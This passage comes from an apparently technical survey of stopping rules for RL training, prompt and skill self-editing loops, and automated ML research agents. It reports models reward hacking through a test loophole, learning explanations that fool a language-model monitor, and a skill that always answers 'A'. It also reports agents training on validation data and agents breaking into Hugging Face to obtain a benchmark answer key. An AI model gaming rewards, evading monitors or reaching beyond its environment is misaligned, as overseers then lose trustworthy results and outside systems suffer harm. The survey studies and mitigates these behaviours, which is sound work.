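SimHack, their simulator, predicts the onset without training the model. For each problem, it stores the probabilities of a correct answer, a hack, and anything else. In each simulated step, it draws a batch of outcomes and compares their rewards with the average for the same problem. Outcomes with above-average rewards become more likely on that problem and on others. SimHack estimates the strength of these effects from a few real runs, and repeating the simulation gives a range of possible onsets.

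Deng and colleagues fitted SimHack to ten runs of the smaller model and used it to predict onsets for the larger one under eight recipes. They compared this with the direct approach of training the larger model five times with each recipe and using those onsets to predict five further runs.

| Measure | SimHack | Five real runs |
|---|---|---|
| Average error in the median onset | 11.3% | 23.5% |
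| Rank correlation between predicted and actual onsets | 0.85 | 0.67 |

Both methods had exactly zero error on one recipe, which used a lower learning rate, probably because no run reached onset before training ended. Without that recipe, SimHack's average error is 12.9%. The ten small runs together took about 133 GPU-hours, and each run of the larger model took about 49, so the simulator saves compute when a developer wants to compare more than a few recipes.

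The order of the problems had a large effect. Deng and colleagues designed several orderings by hand, used SimHack to choose the four most promising, and trained the larger model on them. On average, onset came 96.6% later than with four ordinary orderings, and the share of problems solved honestly before onset was 4.7% higher in relative terms. Putting easy problems first made onset come earlier, possibly because it leaves the hard problems for later, when few correct answers compete with the hacks.

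Sampling more answers per problem also made hacking start earlier. Training can only reinforce a hack that appears in the sample. If 1% of answers are hacks, the chance of at least one is 15% in a sample of 16 answers and 47% in a sample of 64.

A developer could use these predictions to set a fixed budget. Deng and colleagues suggest the 20th percentile of the predicted onsets as a cautious limit, since four out of five runs should reach onset later than that. However, SimHack predicted this percentile only slightly better than five real runs did, and half of all answers already hack at onset, so a sensible budget would end well before that point. The forecasts apply only to loopholes that researchers already know about and can detect in the reference runs. A developer who knows about a loophole before training would usually do better to close it, although Deng and colleagues argue that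 this gets harder as training environments become more complex.

### Halting on an outlier measure

Another approach looks for answers that seem unusual, without specifying the loophole. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* does this with a reward model that compresses each answer into a short list of numbers, typically 128 or 256 of them, before scoring it. Training encourages the reward model to keep only the information that helps it predict people's preferences.

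Before reinforcement learning starts, the developer collects answers from the starting model, represents each as a list of numbers, and calculates the mean and spread of these lists. The developer then measures each later answer's Mahalanobis distance from the mean, which gives more weight to deviations in directions where the original answers varied little. If each list has 128 numbers and the original answers roughly follow a normal distribution, their squared distances average 128, and only 1% exceed about 168. Any answer whose squared distance is above that limit counts as an outlier. The share of outliers should therefore be about 1% at the start, and a sharp rise is the signal to stop.

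In tests with four language models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, the share of outliers stayed low early in training with an ordinary reward model, then rose sharply. *InfoRM* (2024), an earlier version of the work, used a different outlier measure and found similar jumps on 16 datasets. Halting runs of Llama2-7B on this signal worked better than a KL penalty. It also gave a substantially higher win rate than full-length training on the same kind of reward model, on both sets of prompts tested.

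This evidence is weaker than it looks, because GPT-4 both judged the win rates and decided which answers counted as hacked. It checked only for repetition, excessive caution and irrelevant content. The outliers matched those patterns well, but this doesn't show that the measure would detect other kinds of hacking. The measure also depends on the special reward model, since outliers in an ordinary reward model's internal numbers did not reliably correspond to hacked answers.

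Some hacking may not produce outliers. Baldo and colleagues point out that it is harmless for their counseling model to begin one reply with "Okay", but a problem that most of its replies begin that way. A test that examines replies one at a time could accept all of them.

### Halting the run or correcting the reward

Once a detector finds hacking, the developer can also penalize the hacked answers and let the run continue. In Baldo and colleagues' experiments, this worked better than even a perfectly timed halt, but it didn't remove the hacking. Their system found 20 bad habits in the counseling run. The final model's replies showed an average of more than four of these habits without penalties and nearly two with them. Penalties also came late, because the system had to detect a habit in several answers before it could write a penalty for it. For example, the share of replies beginning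 with "Okay" grew as fast as in the uncorrected run until a penalty covered that opening.

Penalties also give the model an incentive to avoid detection. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 on programming problems with the same run_tests() loophole and penalized answers that a monitor flagged. The model still ended up hacking in most runs. When the monitor was another language model, the trained model learned to add innocent-looking explanations and print statements, and the monitor's accuracy fell by 43% in the runs they examined. Accuracy on the same answers also fell by 30% to 34% for three other language models not used in those runs.

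If one monitor supplies penalties and a second one decides when to halt, training against the first can weaken the second. Using detection only to halt runs avoids this problem because no detector's output enters the reward. The detector can still become less useful if the developer keeps restarting runs with new settings until it flags nothing, since that selects for runs whose hacking it misses.

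Wong and colleagues got better results with more careful designs. In a medical chat task, where the model could earn part of the reward by agreeing with a patient's wrong diagnosis, they used a more capable monitor, a lower threshold for flagging answers, and easier questions. These changes cut the hacking rate by 23 percentage points, to the level of a run without the loophole, with no loss of performance. Results elsewhere were worse, and they conclude that no method they tried fully removed hacking without affecting performance.

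Using easier training problems reduced hacking even without a monitor. All runs hacked on a set of problems that the starting model could solve 20% of the time, compared with 60% of runs on a set it could solve 49% of the time. Hacking also began about 70 steps later on the easier set. Doubling the length of the runs on easier problems barely changed the results, so the easier problems seem to have prevented some hacking rather than only delaying it. This is compatible with Deng and colleagues' finding about putting easy problems first, because they compared different orderings of the same problems. Both results fit the idea that hacking spreads when correct answers are rare.

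A developer can also halt a run, learn from the hacked answers and start again. Wong and colleagues trained a detector on the internal activations of models that had hacked in three runs, then repeated those runs with the same random seeds and added penalties from the detector. None of the models ended up hacking in the repeated runs. With new seeds, the detector still suppressed hacking, but the model's activations shifted in ways that made hacks harder to detect. Wong and colleagues consider repeating whole runs too expensive for most large-scale training.

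### Choosing between a guarantee and a detector

Karwowski and colleagues' rule can fail without warning if the true reward is further from the proxy than the developer assumed. A detector can also fail without warning if the model finds a hack that doesn't look like one. Unlike any detector described here, the rule covers every kind of error within the angle θ, including hacks that nobody has thought of. But nobody has yet shown how to calculate a trustworthy θ for a large language model.

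The stopping rule gives up reward in many runs that would have gone well. A detector allows those runs to finish, but responds to reward hacking only after it has begun. The delay is a small problem in most language model training, because developers can save checkpoints and go back to one from before the hacking. A detector combined with regular checkpoints and an outside evaluation is therefore the more practical choice in most cases, even though it offers no guarantees about new hacks.

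Going back to a checkpoint restores only the model. Wong and colleagues mention that agents running on an internal OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, to get the answer key for a cybersecurity benchmark. When an agent can affect systems outside its training environment, it may do damage that no checkpoint can undo before a late halt, so giving up a large share of the reward to stop early could be worthwhile.

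## Agents that rewrite their own prompts and skills

Developers can also improve an AI system by editing a language model's written instructions rather than changing the system's weights. In a self-editing loop, a language model writes these edits. An agent attempts some tasks, a model reads the record of what went wrong and revises the agent's instructions, and a program keeps the revision if the agent then scores higher on a validation set. Testing an edit requires no training, so one run can test many edits, all against the same few dozen or few hundred tasks.

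### GEPA and SkillOpt

*GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) optimizes prompts by keeping a pool of candidates. In each round, it picks a prompt from the pool, runs it on three training tasks, and has a language model rewrite the prompt based on the results. If the new prompt scores higher on the same three tasks, GEPA adds it to the pool and scores it on the whole validation set. When the budget runs out, GEPA returns the prompt with the best average validation score.

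GEPA rewrites prompts that score highest on only some of the validation tasks, as well as the best prompt overall. With the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, this raised scores on four benchmarks by an average of 12.4 percentage points, compared with 6.1 for a version that always rewrote the best prompt so far. That version tended to find one improvement and then use up its budget on failed attempts to refine it. A patience rule, which stops a search after a set number of attempts without improvement, would have saved that budget, but better prompts were still possible with a different search method.

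According to GEPA's documentation, the most common stopping condition is a cap on the number of evaluations. Developers can add a time limit, a target score or a rule that stops the search after a set period without improvement. The cap can be much higher than the search needs. On IFBench, a test of following precise instructions, GEPA found its best prompt after 678 runs of the system, less than a fifth of the 3,593 in its budget.

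*SkillOpt* (Yang, Gong et al., 2026) applies a similar loop to a skill, a document of procedures that an agent reads before it starts work. One model does the tasks, and a second reads batches of successes and failures and proposes additions, deletions and replacements. By default, SkillOpt applies at most four edits per step, falling to two later in the run. The revised skill must score higher on the validation set than the current one, so ties are rejected. The second model also receives a record of which edits failed and how much each lowered the score, which reveals more about the validation set than the accept or reject decision alone would.

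With GPT-5.5 in both roles, SkillOpt raised the average test score on six benchmarks from 58.8% to 82.3%. All of this gain came from one to four accepted updates per benchmark. On OfficeQA, which asks questions about office documents, a single update raised the score from 33.1% to 72.1%. A typical learned rule is to write computed values into a spreadsheet instead of relying on Excel to recalculate formulas. Each run used 21 million to 214 million tokens, and most of the edits tried were not accepted.

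Other results are less impressive. In *Prompt Optimization Is a Coin Flip*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues ran six methods on four tasks with Claude Haiku, and 49% of the 72 runs scored below the unoptimized model. On one task, though, all six methods helped. Even GEPA can lower performance when the validation tasks differ from the real ones. IFBench tests kinds of instructions that appear in neither the training nor the validation data, and a variant of GEPA that merges prompts from different candidates lowered Qwen3's score on it from 36.9% to 28.2%.

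### How lucky edits accumulate

A false commit is a change that the loop keeps even though it brings no real improvement. Suppose the validation set has 40 questions, and a new prompt that is no better than the current one gives a different result on ten of them. If each of the ten is equally likely to favor either prompt, the new prompt scores higher 38% of the time and ties 25% of the time.

The number of false commits depends on how the program scores the incumbent. If it stores the incumbent's score, each edit accepted by luck raises the score that the next one must beat. A hundred candidates that are only as good as the incumbent will then produce about four false commits on average, or fewer if ties are common. This is the same problem as overtuning in hyperparameter search. Some programs instead score the incumbent again in every round, and language models usually give somewhat different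 answers each time. An edit accepted by luck then stays in the prompt, but the next candidate doesn't have to beat its lucky score, so a hundred such candidates produce about 38 false commits.

A larger validation set reduces noise only slowly, because halving the noise takes four times as many questions. The usual statistical correction for repeated tests divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests. That number is unknown in an open-ended run, and if it is large, each test becomes so strict that it misses real improvements.

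### Testing by betting

*PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) replaces the rule "keep the new prompt if its score went up" with a test that a program can run after every question. PACE runs the old and new prompts on the same questions and ignores those that both get right or both get wrong. If the new prompt is no better than the old one, it has at most a 50% chance of being the one that got each remaining question right.

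Suppose a gambler starts with a wealth of 1 and bets half of their current wealth on the new prompt at every toss. A win multiplies the wealth by 1.5 and a loss by 0.5. These factors average 1, so in a fair game the gambler's expected wealth never rises above 1. The chance of ever reaching 20 is therefore at most 1 in 20. If it were higher, the gambler could stop on reaching 20 and have an average wealth above 1, which is impossible in a fair game. This result is called Ville's inequality.

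PACE keeps the change as soon as the wealth reaches 20, and rejects it if the questions run out first. Eight straight wins are enough, because 1.5⁸ is 25.6. With one loss along the way, the new prompt needs ten wins, and with three losses it needs 13. The 5% limit holds no matter how often the program checks the result. With an ordinary significance test, someone who checks after every question and stops at the first significant result will be wrong far more than 5% of the time.

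PACE misses small improvements. A new prompt needs at least eight more wins than losses, which on a set of 40 questions is a gain of 20 percentage points. More questions don't always solve this. Suppose a new prompt wins 60% of the questions on which the two prompts differ. A loss shrinks the gambler's wealth by a larger factor than a win grows it, so the wealth tends to shrink, and PACE would reject this better prompt more than half the time even with unlimited questions. Betting 20% of the wealth instead of half would make it grow fastest for such a prompt, but the wealth would still typically take about 150 differing questions to reach 20.

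### What PACE kept and rejected

ZayxShawn tested PACE on small Qwen2.5 models that solved school mathematics problems. In each round, another model proposed one edit to the prompt. The validation set had 40 questions. A separate set of 120, which played no part in deciding which edits to accept, was used to test whether each accepted edit had really helped.

In the first experiment, the starting prompt contained a harmful instruction. Removing it was a large, real improvement, while many other edits were useless. In the second experiment, no large improvement was available, and the model's answers varied from run to run. "Greedy" in the table means keeping any edit that raises the score.

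| Experiment | Model size (parameters) | Greedy: edits kept per run | Greedy: share false | Greedy: change in accuracy (points) | PACE: edits kept per run | PACE: change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One real improvement | 1.5 billion | 3.4 | 42% | +57 | 1.0 | +57 |
| One real improvement | 3 billion | 3.0 | 30% | +54 | 1.0 | +74 |
| No large improvement | 0.5 billion | 20.7 | 82% | −5 | 0.3 | 0 |
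| No large improvement | 1.5 billion | 15.3 | 72% | −3 | 0.3 | −1 |
| No large improvement | 3 billion | 13.3 | 100% | 0 | 0.0 | 0 |

In the first experiment, PACE kept only the real improvement in every run. Its 20-point lead with the largest model is uncertain because the results of greedy acceptance varied widely over only five runs. The second experiment gives stronger evidence that greedy acceptance keeps making unnecessary edits, and ZayxShawn found the same pattern on another arithmetic benchmark and on science questions. The edits did little damage on average, except to the smallest model.

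Much of the benefit comes from requiring solid evidence of any kind. A conventional paired test with a fixed number of questions did as well as PACE in the first experiment and nearly as well in the second. Betting mainly saves effort, since it lets PACE stop early when the result is clear. With the 1.5-billion-parameter model, PACE needed 18% fewer evaluations than greedy acceptance. When ZayxShawn made the harmful instruction milder, so that removing it was worth 18 points, greedy acceptance gained all 18 and PACE gained an average of 14, but greedy acceptance also made false commits and PACE made none.

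PACE has been tested only on edits to prompts, not skills or code, and only with one family of models with at most 3 billion parameters. The 5% limit applies to each edit separately, so a run with 200 useless proposals could have up to ten false commits on average. The coin-toss argument weakens if the model that proposes edits has learned from earlier results on the same 40 questions, because an edit can then fit those questions without helping on others. ZayxShawn treats that risk as something to measure and offers no proof against it.

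### Deciding when the whole run should end

PACE can reject a hundred edits in a row without ending the run. In *When Is Enough Enough in Self-Evolving LLM Systems?*, Yin, Liu and Qi (2026) use betting to decide when to stop and which version to return. Their procedure needs only the task-by-task results that systems such as SkillOpt and GEPA already produce.

The developer sets a minimum worthwhile gain, ε, which is one percentage point in the main experiments. The procedure tests whether new proposals still raise validation accuracy by at least ε on average. It counts rejected proposals too, because the incumbent's score stays flat during a string of rejections and doesn't show how close those proposals came to being accepted.

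This time the gambler bets against the proposals. For each validation task, let X be +1 if the new version solves a task that the incumbent fails, −1 in the opposite case, and 0 if the result is unchanged. The program multiplies the wealth by

1 + λ(ε − X),

where λ is the share of wealth at stake. It adapts to earlier results but never exceeds one half. At λ = 0.5, a win for the new version multiplies the wealth by 0.505, a loss by 1.505 and an unchanged task by 1.005. That last factor adds up: 200 unchanged tasks multiply the wealth by 2.7. An alarm ends the run when the wealth reaches 1/δ, where δ controls how cautious the procedure is. With δ = 0.05 the threshold is 20, which takes four rounds in which nothing changes.

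A single gambler who started in round 1 would be slow to detect a stall. If the first edit does better than the previous version on 12 tasks and worse on two, the gambler's wealth falls to about 0.002, and later rounds must first make up for that loss. Yin and colleagues therefore start a new gambler with a wealth of 1 in every round, and stop when any gambler's wealth reaches the threshold. If the next three rounds multiply wealth by 3, 2.5 and 3, the first gambler still has less than 0.1, while the one who started in round 2 has 22.5.

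| Gambler started in | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 | After round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 0.002 | 0.006 | 0.015 | 0.045 |
| Round 2 | – | 3 | 7.5 | 22.5 |
| Round 3 | – | – | 2.5 | 7.5 |
| Round 4 | – | – | – | 3 |

The alarm comes in round 4. The procedure then estimates when worthwhile improvement ended from the round in which the richest gambler started, because gamblers who started earlier lost money on the real improvement and those who started later missed part of the stall. Here the richest gambler started in round 2, so the procedure returns the version from the end of round 1. Yin and colleagues prove that the error in this estimate shrinks in proportion to the number of validation tasks. The proof covers only a fixed λ, but in their experiments fixed and adaptive bets gave the same estimate every time.

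### Results on five benchmarks

The main experiments used SkillOpt with the model DeepSeek V4 Flash. SearchQA contains trivia questions and GSM8K school mathematics.

| | SearchQA | GSM8K | OfficeQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validation tasks | 200 | 200 | 24 |
| Alarm | Round 4 of 40 | Round 4 of 40 | Round 8 of 16 |
| Version returned | Round 1 | Round 1 | Round 4 |
| Tokens saved | 91.6% | 89.8% | 48.4% |
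| Test accuracy before editing | 77.21% | 84.00% | 14.53% |
| Test accuracy, full run | 82.00% | 98.20% | 33.72% |
| Test accuracy, version returned | 82.43% | 97.40% | 32.56% |
| 95% interval for the difference (points) | −1.10 to 1.96 | −1.91 to 0.31 | −8.72 to 6.39 |

On SearchQA, the last 36 rounds used more than 90% of the tokens and brought no measurable benefit. The OfficeQA result is much less certain because its interval includes a loss of 8.7 points, nearly half of what the full run gained.

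On GSM8K, with all three models tested, the returned version scored 0.8 to 1.6 points below the full run's choice. The interval for each difference includes zero, and in a further run with half as many validation tasks, the returned version scored 0.4 points higher. Stopping early may slightly reduce accuracy on GSM8K, but most developers would accept that for savings of 85% to 93%. Qwen3-32B improved more slowly than DeepSeek, so its alarms came later, at round 8 on GSM8K and round 12 on SearchQA. With GEPA in place of SkillOpt, the alarms came at rounds 5 and 6 and saved roughly 65% to 75% of the tokens.

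A run on SpreadsheetBench tested whether the procedure lets productive optimization continue. Validation accuracy rose from 37.5% to 70% over 16 rounds, with gains as late as round 11, and the procedure raised no alarm. This is reassuring, but it is only one run, and the small number of validation tasks also makes alarms less likely.

The fifth benchmark, LiveMath, has multiple-choice questions on research mathematics, and its validation set had only 18 of them. SkillOpt made one real improvement early and then little progress. In round 16 it accepted a skill that told the model to answer "A" without reasoning. "A" was the correct answer unusually often, so the validation score jumped. The alarm had already come in round 8, and the procedure returned the version from round 1.

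Yin and colleagues point out that their procedure doesn't detect reward hacking. It avoided this case because the useful edits ran out several rounds before the bad edit appeared. If SkillOpt had proposed the same skill in round 3, the jump in score would have counted as strong evidence that the run was still worthwhile.

Yin and colleagues compare their procedure with running the full budget but not with a patience rule, so it is unclear how much of the saving depends on the betting. A developer could find out with little computation by replaying the saved scores of old runs under both rules.

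### What the guarantee covers

With δ = 0.05, the procedure guarantees an average of at least 20 rounds before a false alarm, which is weak for a 40-round run. Each gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm, but a new one starts every round, so the limit on the total chance grows to 20% by round 4 and 100% by round 20. To keep the total chance to at most 5% over all 40 rounds, a developer can set δ to 0.05/40 = 0.00125, which raises the threshold from 20 to 800. With 200 validation tasks, the alarm would then take seven unchanged rounds instead of four, which is still a small part of the budget.

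Even this promise depends on two main assumptions that real runs can break. The first is that an edit's results on different tasks are independent. If an edit to the answer format makes dozens of answers right or wrong together, the wealth changes as if each answer were separate evidence. The second is that once proposals stop being worthwhile, they never become worthwhile again. But Yin and colleagues note that an apparent plateau can be followed by further improvement, as it was on SpreadsheetBench.

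The average gain of all proposals is the wrong measure of whether to continue, because the loop discards bad proposals, which waste tokens but do no other harm. Suppose nine out of ten proposals lower accuracy by 3 points and the tenth raises it by 10. The average is a loss of 1.7 points, so an alarm will probably come soon. Yet ten more rounds would add 10 points on average, provided the loop judges each proposal correctly. Weitzman's rule for opening boxes avoids this mistake because it counts only gains over the incumbent. The formal guarantee applies only while every proposal has an expected gain of at least ε, which is a much stronger condition than the search still being worth running.

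This matters most when the validation set is small. With OfficeQA's 24 tasks, it would take 26 rounds in which nothing changed to trigger an alarm. The alarm came in round 8, so it must have been caused largely by proposals that did worse than the incumbent. Those proposals show that SkillOpt was producing poor edits at the time, but they are weaker evidence that no good edit remained.

### A clinical prompt that stopped finding cases

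*Optimization Instability in Autonomous Agentic Workflows for Clinical Symptom Detection* (Cagan, Fard and colleagues, 2026) shows how badly an optimization loop can behave when what it looks for is rare. The system it studies, Pythia, used the language model Llama 3.1 70B to decide whether a clinical note mentioned a symptom. It started with only the symptom's name. In each round, other agents analyzed either the missed cases or the false alarms, then rewrote the prompt. Pythia used 200 notes to revise the prompt and another 200 for validation.

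The score was F1, which is high only if the prompt finds most of the real cases and raises few false alarms.

| Symptom | Share of notes | F1, round 1 | F1, round 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortness of breath | 23% | 0.75 | 0.41 |
| Chest pain | 12% | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| Brain fog after Covid | 3% | 0.25 | 0.09 |

For brain fog, sensitivity (the share of real cases found) swung between 1.0 and 0.0. Edits that reduced false alarms made the prompt too strict, and edits that recovered the missed cases made it too loose. In rounds 3 and 6 the prompt found no cases but was still 95% to 97% accurate. Only six of the 200 validation notes mentioned brain fog, so a prompt that always answers "no" is right 97% of the time. Cagan and colleagues say performance fell more for rarer symptoms. Their figures only partly support this, because performance fell far more for shortness of breath, the most common symptom,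 than for chest pain.

They tried two remedies. The first was a guiding agent that told the system to try a different direction whenever a round brought no improvement. This steadied the scores on the development notes, where the best F1 for brain fog reached 0.47, but the same prompt scored 0.00 on the validation notes. The guiding agent had helped the system fit the few cases in the development notes. This did not happen with shortness of breath, where the validation F1 was 0.75.

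The second remedy was to run all seven rounds and then choose the prompt with the best F1 on the development notes. This avoided the collapse, and for each of the three symptoms the chosen prompt came from round 1. Massachusetts General Hospital's *Optimization Instability in Autonomous Agents* (2026), a summary of the work, concludes "Let it run, then pick the best outcome." But stopping after the first round would have given the same three prompts for about a seventh of the effort, so the experiment is better evidence for saving every version than for running all seven rounds.

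The brain fog prompt from round 2 also scored higher on the validation notes than the one selected, with an F1 of 0.44 compared with 0.25. But six cases are too few to choose reliably between the two prompts, because a single note can account for that gap. A prompt that finds one of the six cases and raises one false alarm has an F1 of 0.25, and finding one more case raises it to 0.44.

### When it is safe to pick the best past version

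Choosing the highest-scoring version works well when the errors in the scores are random and about equally large for every version. The choice is more reliable with a larger validation set. Chance typically shifts the gap between two versions' scores by about 2 percentage points if they give different results on 20 of 200 tasks, and by about 11 points if they differ on four of 18.

Choosing the version with the best score is unsafe when the score rewards the wrong thing. Selecting for accuracy could have picked a brain fog prompt that found no cases. On LiveMath, picking the best validation score after the full run would probably have returned the skill that always answers "A". Anyone who read that skill would have seen the problem at once. Reading the skills is practical because SkillOpt's final documents had fewer than 2,000 tokens.

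Yin and colleagues' procedure is less exposed to a single lucky or hacked score late in a run because it chooses the version from just before progress stalled, but it gives up any real improvement made after that point. A developer can reduce both risks by saving a few versions, including the original, and scoring them once on tasks that the loop has never used. If two versions get different results on a tenth of tasks, the developer needs about 1,000 new tasks to detect a difference of 2 percentage points with reasonable confidence. With fewer tasks, the developer can treat close versions as tied and keep the earlier one, which contains fewer edits that might cause problems elsewhere.

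## Agents that run machine learning research in a loop

An agent that can rewrite a prompt can also rewrite the program that trains a model. Each trial then requires a training run, and the agent may change anything from the learning rate to the network's design. The best-known example is *karpathy/autoresearch*, an overnight research loop that Andrej Karpathy released in March 2026.

### A loop with no stopping rule

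Karpathy's agent edits one file of about 630 lines, which contains the model and its training procedure. It tries to lower the validation loss, measured in bits per byte of text. *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (2026) restates the rules, under which the agent can change the architecture, the optimizer or the batch size, but not the five-minute limit on training, the data or the scoring code. The time limit allows up to 12 experiments an hour. In one run, the agent kept 15 changes out of 83 experiments, according to a chart by Karpathy that Garry's List reproduces.

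Karpathy's instructions to the agent, in a file called program.md, include no rule for ending the loop. Verdent, which makes AI coding tools, quotes the instructions "NEVER STOP" and "do NOT pause to ask the human if you should continue", given because the human might be asleep. This wording conflicts with Fortune's (2026) report that the instructions specify when the agent should stop looping. The five-minute limit applies only to each experiment, so the run continues until someone interrupts it.

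Some later systems let the agent end a single training run early. In *AutoResearch-RL* (2026), a monitor can abort a run before its time is up, but the loop around it runs indefinitely. *Athanor* (2026) describes an agent that compared a model's validation answers before training with those at step 25. It counted an answer as stuck in repetition if the last 6,000 characters could be compressed to under 15% of their size. The agent stopped the job after 2 hours and 40 minutes, changed how the model generated answers during training, and started again.

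Improvements are rare in long loops. In *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes*, Ning, Li and colleagues (2026) ran 1,197 trials on three training tasks without human choices during the search, and only 45 trials produced an improvement that the loop kept. On the largest task, the first 200 trials lowered the validation loss by 0.73%, and all 900 lowered it by 0.81%. The last 700 trials used up to 930 GPU-hours of training and brought about a tenth of the gain, and some of that tenth may be luck.

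### Why adaptive reuse is risky

Suppose a developer fixes a list of k models in advance and measures their error rates on n validation examples. The chance that any of these error rates is off by more than ε is at most

2k × e^(−2ε²n).

With 5,000 examples and 50 models, there is a 95% probability that every measured error rate will be within 2.8 percentage points of the true one. Even with a million models, the margin is only 4.2 points.

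This formula no longer applies when earlier scores influence later models, as they do in every research loop. The later models then depend on the validation examples, even if the agent never sees those examples. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack on competition leaderboards that shows how much this can inflate scores. Suppose a competitor submits 1,000 lists of random answers to 4,000 yes-or-no questions. The best single list will match about 52.6% of the hidden answers. A majority vote of the roughly 500 lists that scored above half will match about 61%. On new questions, either submission would be right only half the time.

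### The ladder mechanism

Blum and Hardt's remedy, the ladder mechanism, reveals less about error rates. It reports a new error rate, rounded to a multiple of a margin η, only if that rate beats the best so far by more than η. Otherwise it repeats the previous best. With η = 0.01 and a best error of 0.20, it reports 0.20 for candidates with errors of 0.195 and 0.23, and 0.18 for a candidate with an error of 0.184.

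The protection comes from how few different series of replies are possible. An error rate between 0 and 1 can fall by 0.01 at most 100 times, so in a long search nearly all replies are repeats. The competitor's next model depends only on the replies so far, which means that each possible series of replies leads to one model. Blum and Hardt list every model that could arise in this way and apply the formula for a fixed list to all of them. With k submissions, the error in the reported best score is at most on the order of

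(log(kn)/n)^(1/3).

Under the majority-vote attack, the error of an ordinary leaderboard grows like √(k/n), where k is the number of submissions and n is the number of test examples. The number of submissions affects the ladder's error far less, and the ladder needs no limit on submissions.

η is hard to choose in advance, so Blum and Hardt also give a version that sets the margin from the data. The margin is the standard deviation of the difference between two models' errors, divided by √n. If exactly one of the two models is right on 10% of 4,000 examples, the margin is 0.5 points, or 20 examples. This is a lenient test, equivalent to a significance level of about 15%, but it withstood the majority-vote attack. On 1,785 real submissions to a photo-rating competition, it produced almost the same ranking as the ordinary leaderboard.

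That competition had shown little overfitting in the first place. Blum and Hardt suggest this is because people who use held-out data only to check whether their latest model clearly beats their previous best are in effect following the ladder. Karpathy's rule of keeping improvements and reverting everything else is similar, but it has no fixed margin, and the agent also reads the exact score of every failed experiment.

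Running many agents in parallel can weaken the ladder's protection. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the data the ladder needs grows in proportion to the number of accounts a competitor holds. By the same reasoning, ten agents with separate ladders on one validation set would need about ten times as much data for the same guarantee. If all ten share one incumbent and one record of replies, they count as a single competitor.

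### An improvement budget

In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) reduced the feedback to one bit, which tells the agent after each experiment only whether the new model beat the best so far. They tested this with Claude Opus agents on eight datasets, covering tables, images, sentiment, language modeling, image generation and reward modeling. The agents' instructions resembled Karpathy's, including the line "LOOP FOREVER". On all eight datasets, agents with one-bit feedback matched or slightly outperformed agents that saw full scores, when tested on examples not used in the search. Apparently the agents mostly chose between strategies that differed enough for one bit to suffice.

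One-bit feedback also makes the possible histories easy to count. Suppose the search allows 50 queries and at most seven improvements. The first model always counts as an improvement because there is nothing to beat. The second improvement can come at any of the other 49 queries, so there are 49 possible histories at that point. For the j-th improvement the number is

N_j = C(49, j − 1),

the number of ways to choose j − 1 queries out of 49. If δ is the permitted chance of error, divided equally among the seven improvements, the margin for the j-th improvement is

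ε_j = √(ln(2N_j × 7/δ) / 2n).

The table gives the margins for 5,000 validation examples and δ = 5%.

| Improvement | Possible histories | Margin (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2.4 |
| 2 | 49 | 3.1 |
| 3 | 1,176 | 3.6 |
| 4 | 18,424 | 3.9 |
| 5 | 211,876 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 1,906,884 | 4.5 |
| 7 | 13,983,816 | 4.7 |

With 95% probability, every incumbent's true accuracy is within that incumbent's margin of its validation accuracy. If the program instead reported the exact number of correct answers each time, the same argument would give a margin of about 20 points for the fiftieth model.

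The cap on improvements is itself a stopping rule, because the program ends the search at the seventh improvement even if queries remain. It counts successes, rather than failures as patience rules do, because failures are common and reveal little. With 500 queries, the margin at the seventh improvement would be 6.0 points with the cap and about 19 without it.

Bertran and colleagues' ladder counts any improvement against the budget, however small, so a few lucky results can use it up. Requiring a minimum margin, as Blum and Hardt do, or an acceptance test such as PACE would reserve the budget for larger changes. The developer has to fix both limits before the search begins, since choosing them after seeing the results invalidates the guarantee. Once the budget runs out, the developer can stop or collect new validation examples.

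The margins are wide compared with the usual gains from late-stage research. In Bertran and colleagues' experiments, a tighter formula for classification reduced them to between 0.6 and 2.5 points, and the actual gaps between validation and holdout accuracy were at most 1.9 points. With the simpler formula, a margin of half a point at the seventh improvement would require about 440,000 validation examples. A developer who wants to confirm a gain of 0.2 points will usually do better to test the final model once on fresh data.

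### Compression as a test for overfitting

Bertran and colleagues also asked how much information about the validation set ends up in the winning strategy. After an agent had searched with full scores, a second agent summarized its strategy in at most 32 tokens. A third agent then trained a model using only this summary and the training data. One summary, for an image classifier, listed little more than the layer sizes, the dropout rate and the optimizer settings.

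Across the eight datasets, the agents found 41 successive improvements. In 38 cases, the model trained from the summary scored no more than 5% worse (in relative terms) than the original. The three failures were on the image datasets ImageNet and CIFAR-10. In a separate language-modeling test, performance held up with 16-token summaries but dropped sharply with eight-token ones, which left out details such as the batch size. Without a summary, the third agent only did about as well as the first agent's first attempt, so the summaries carried useful information.

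A strategy that fits into a few words can't contain much detail about thousands of validation examples, so compression limits overfitting. It doesn't rule overfitting out, because a lucky random seed also fits into a few tokens. The formal guarantee is also weak. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and 5,000 examples, the margin for a 32-token summary is about 20 points, and it applies to the model reproduced from the summary, not to the original.

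Bertran and colleagues provoked overfitting to check that the test could fail. They told agents that their only objective was to maximize the validation score, and let them read the validation examples and labels. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the holdout result. The agents had trained their models on the validation data. Summaries of up to 128 tokens failed to reproduce the validation score at all 38 of these checkpoints, and at only six of the other 64.

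This experiment can't isolate the instruction's effect, because every agent that received it also got full access to the validation data. The validation sets were also smaller than before on five of the eight datasets, and some labels were wrong on two of those five. CIFAR-10's validation set shrank from 5,000 images to 200.

A developer could use the test to select the output, returning the latest version that a fresh agent can reproduce from a short summary. This requires at least one extra training run per version. The test would catch a model trained on validation data, but probably not a half-percent gain that came from luck.

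### Long searches on MLE-bench

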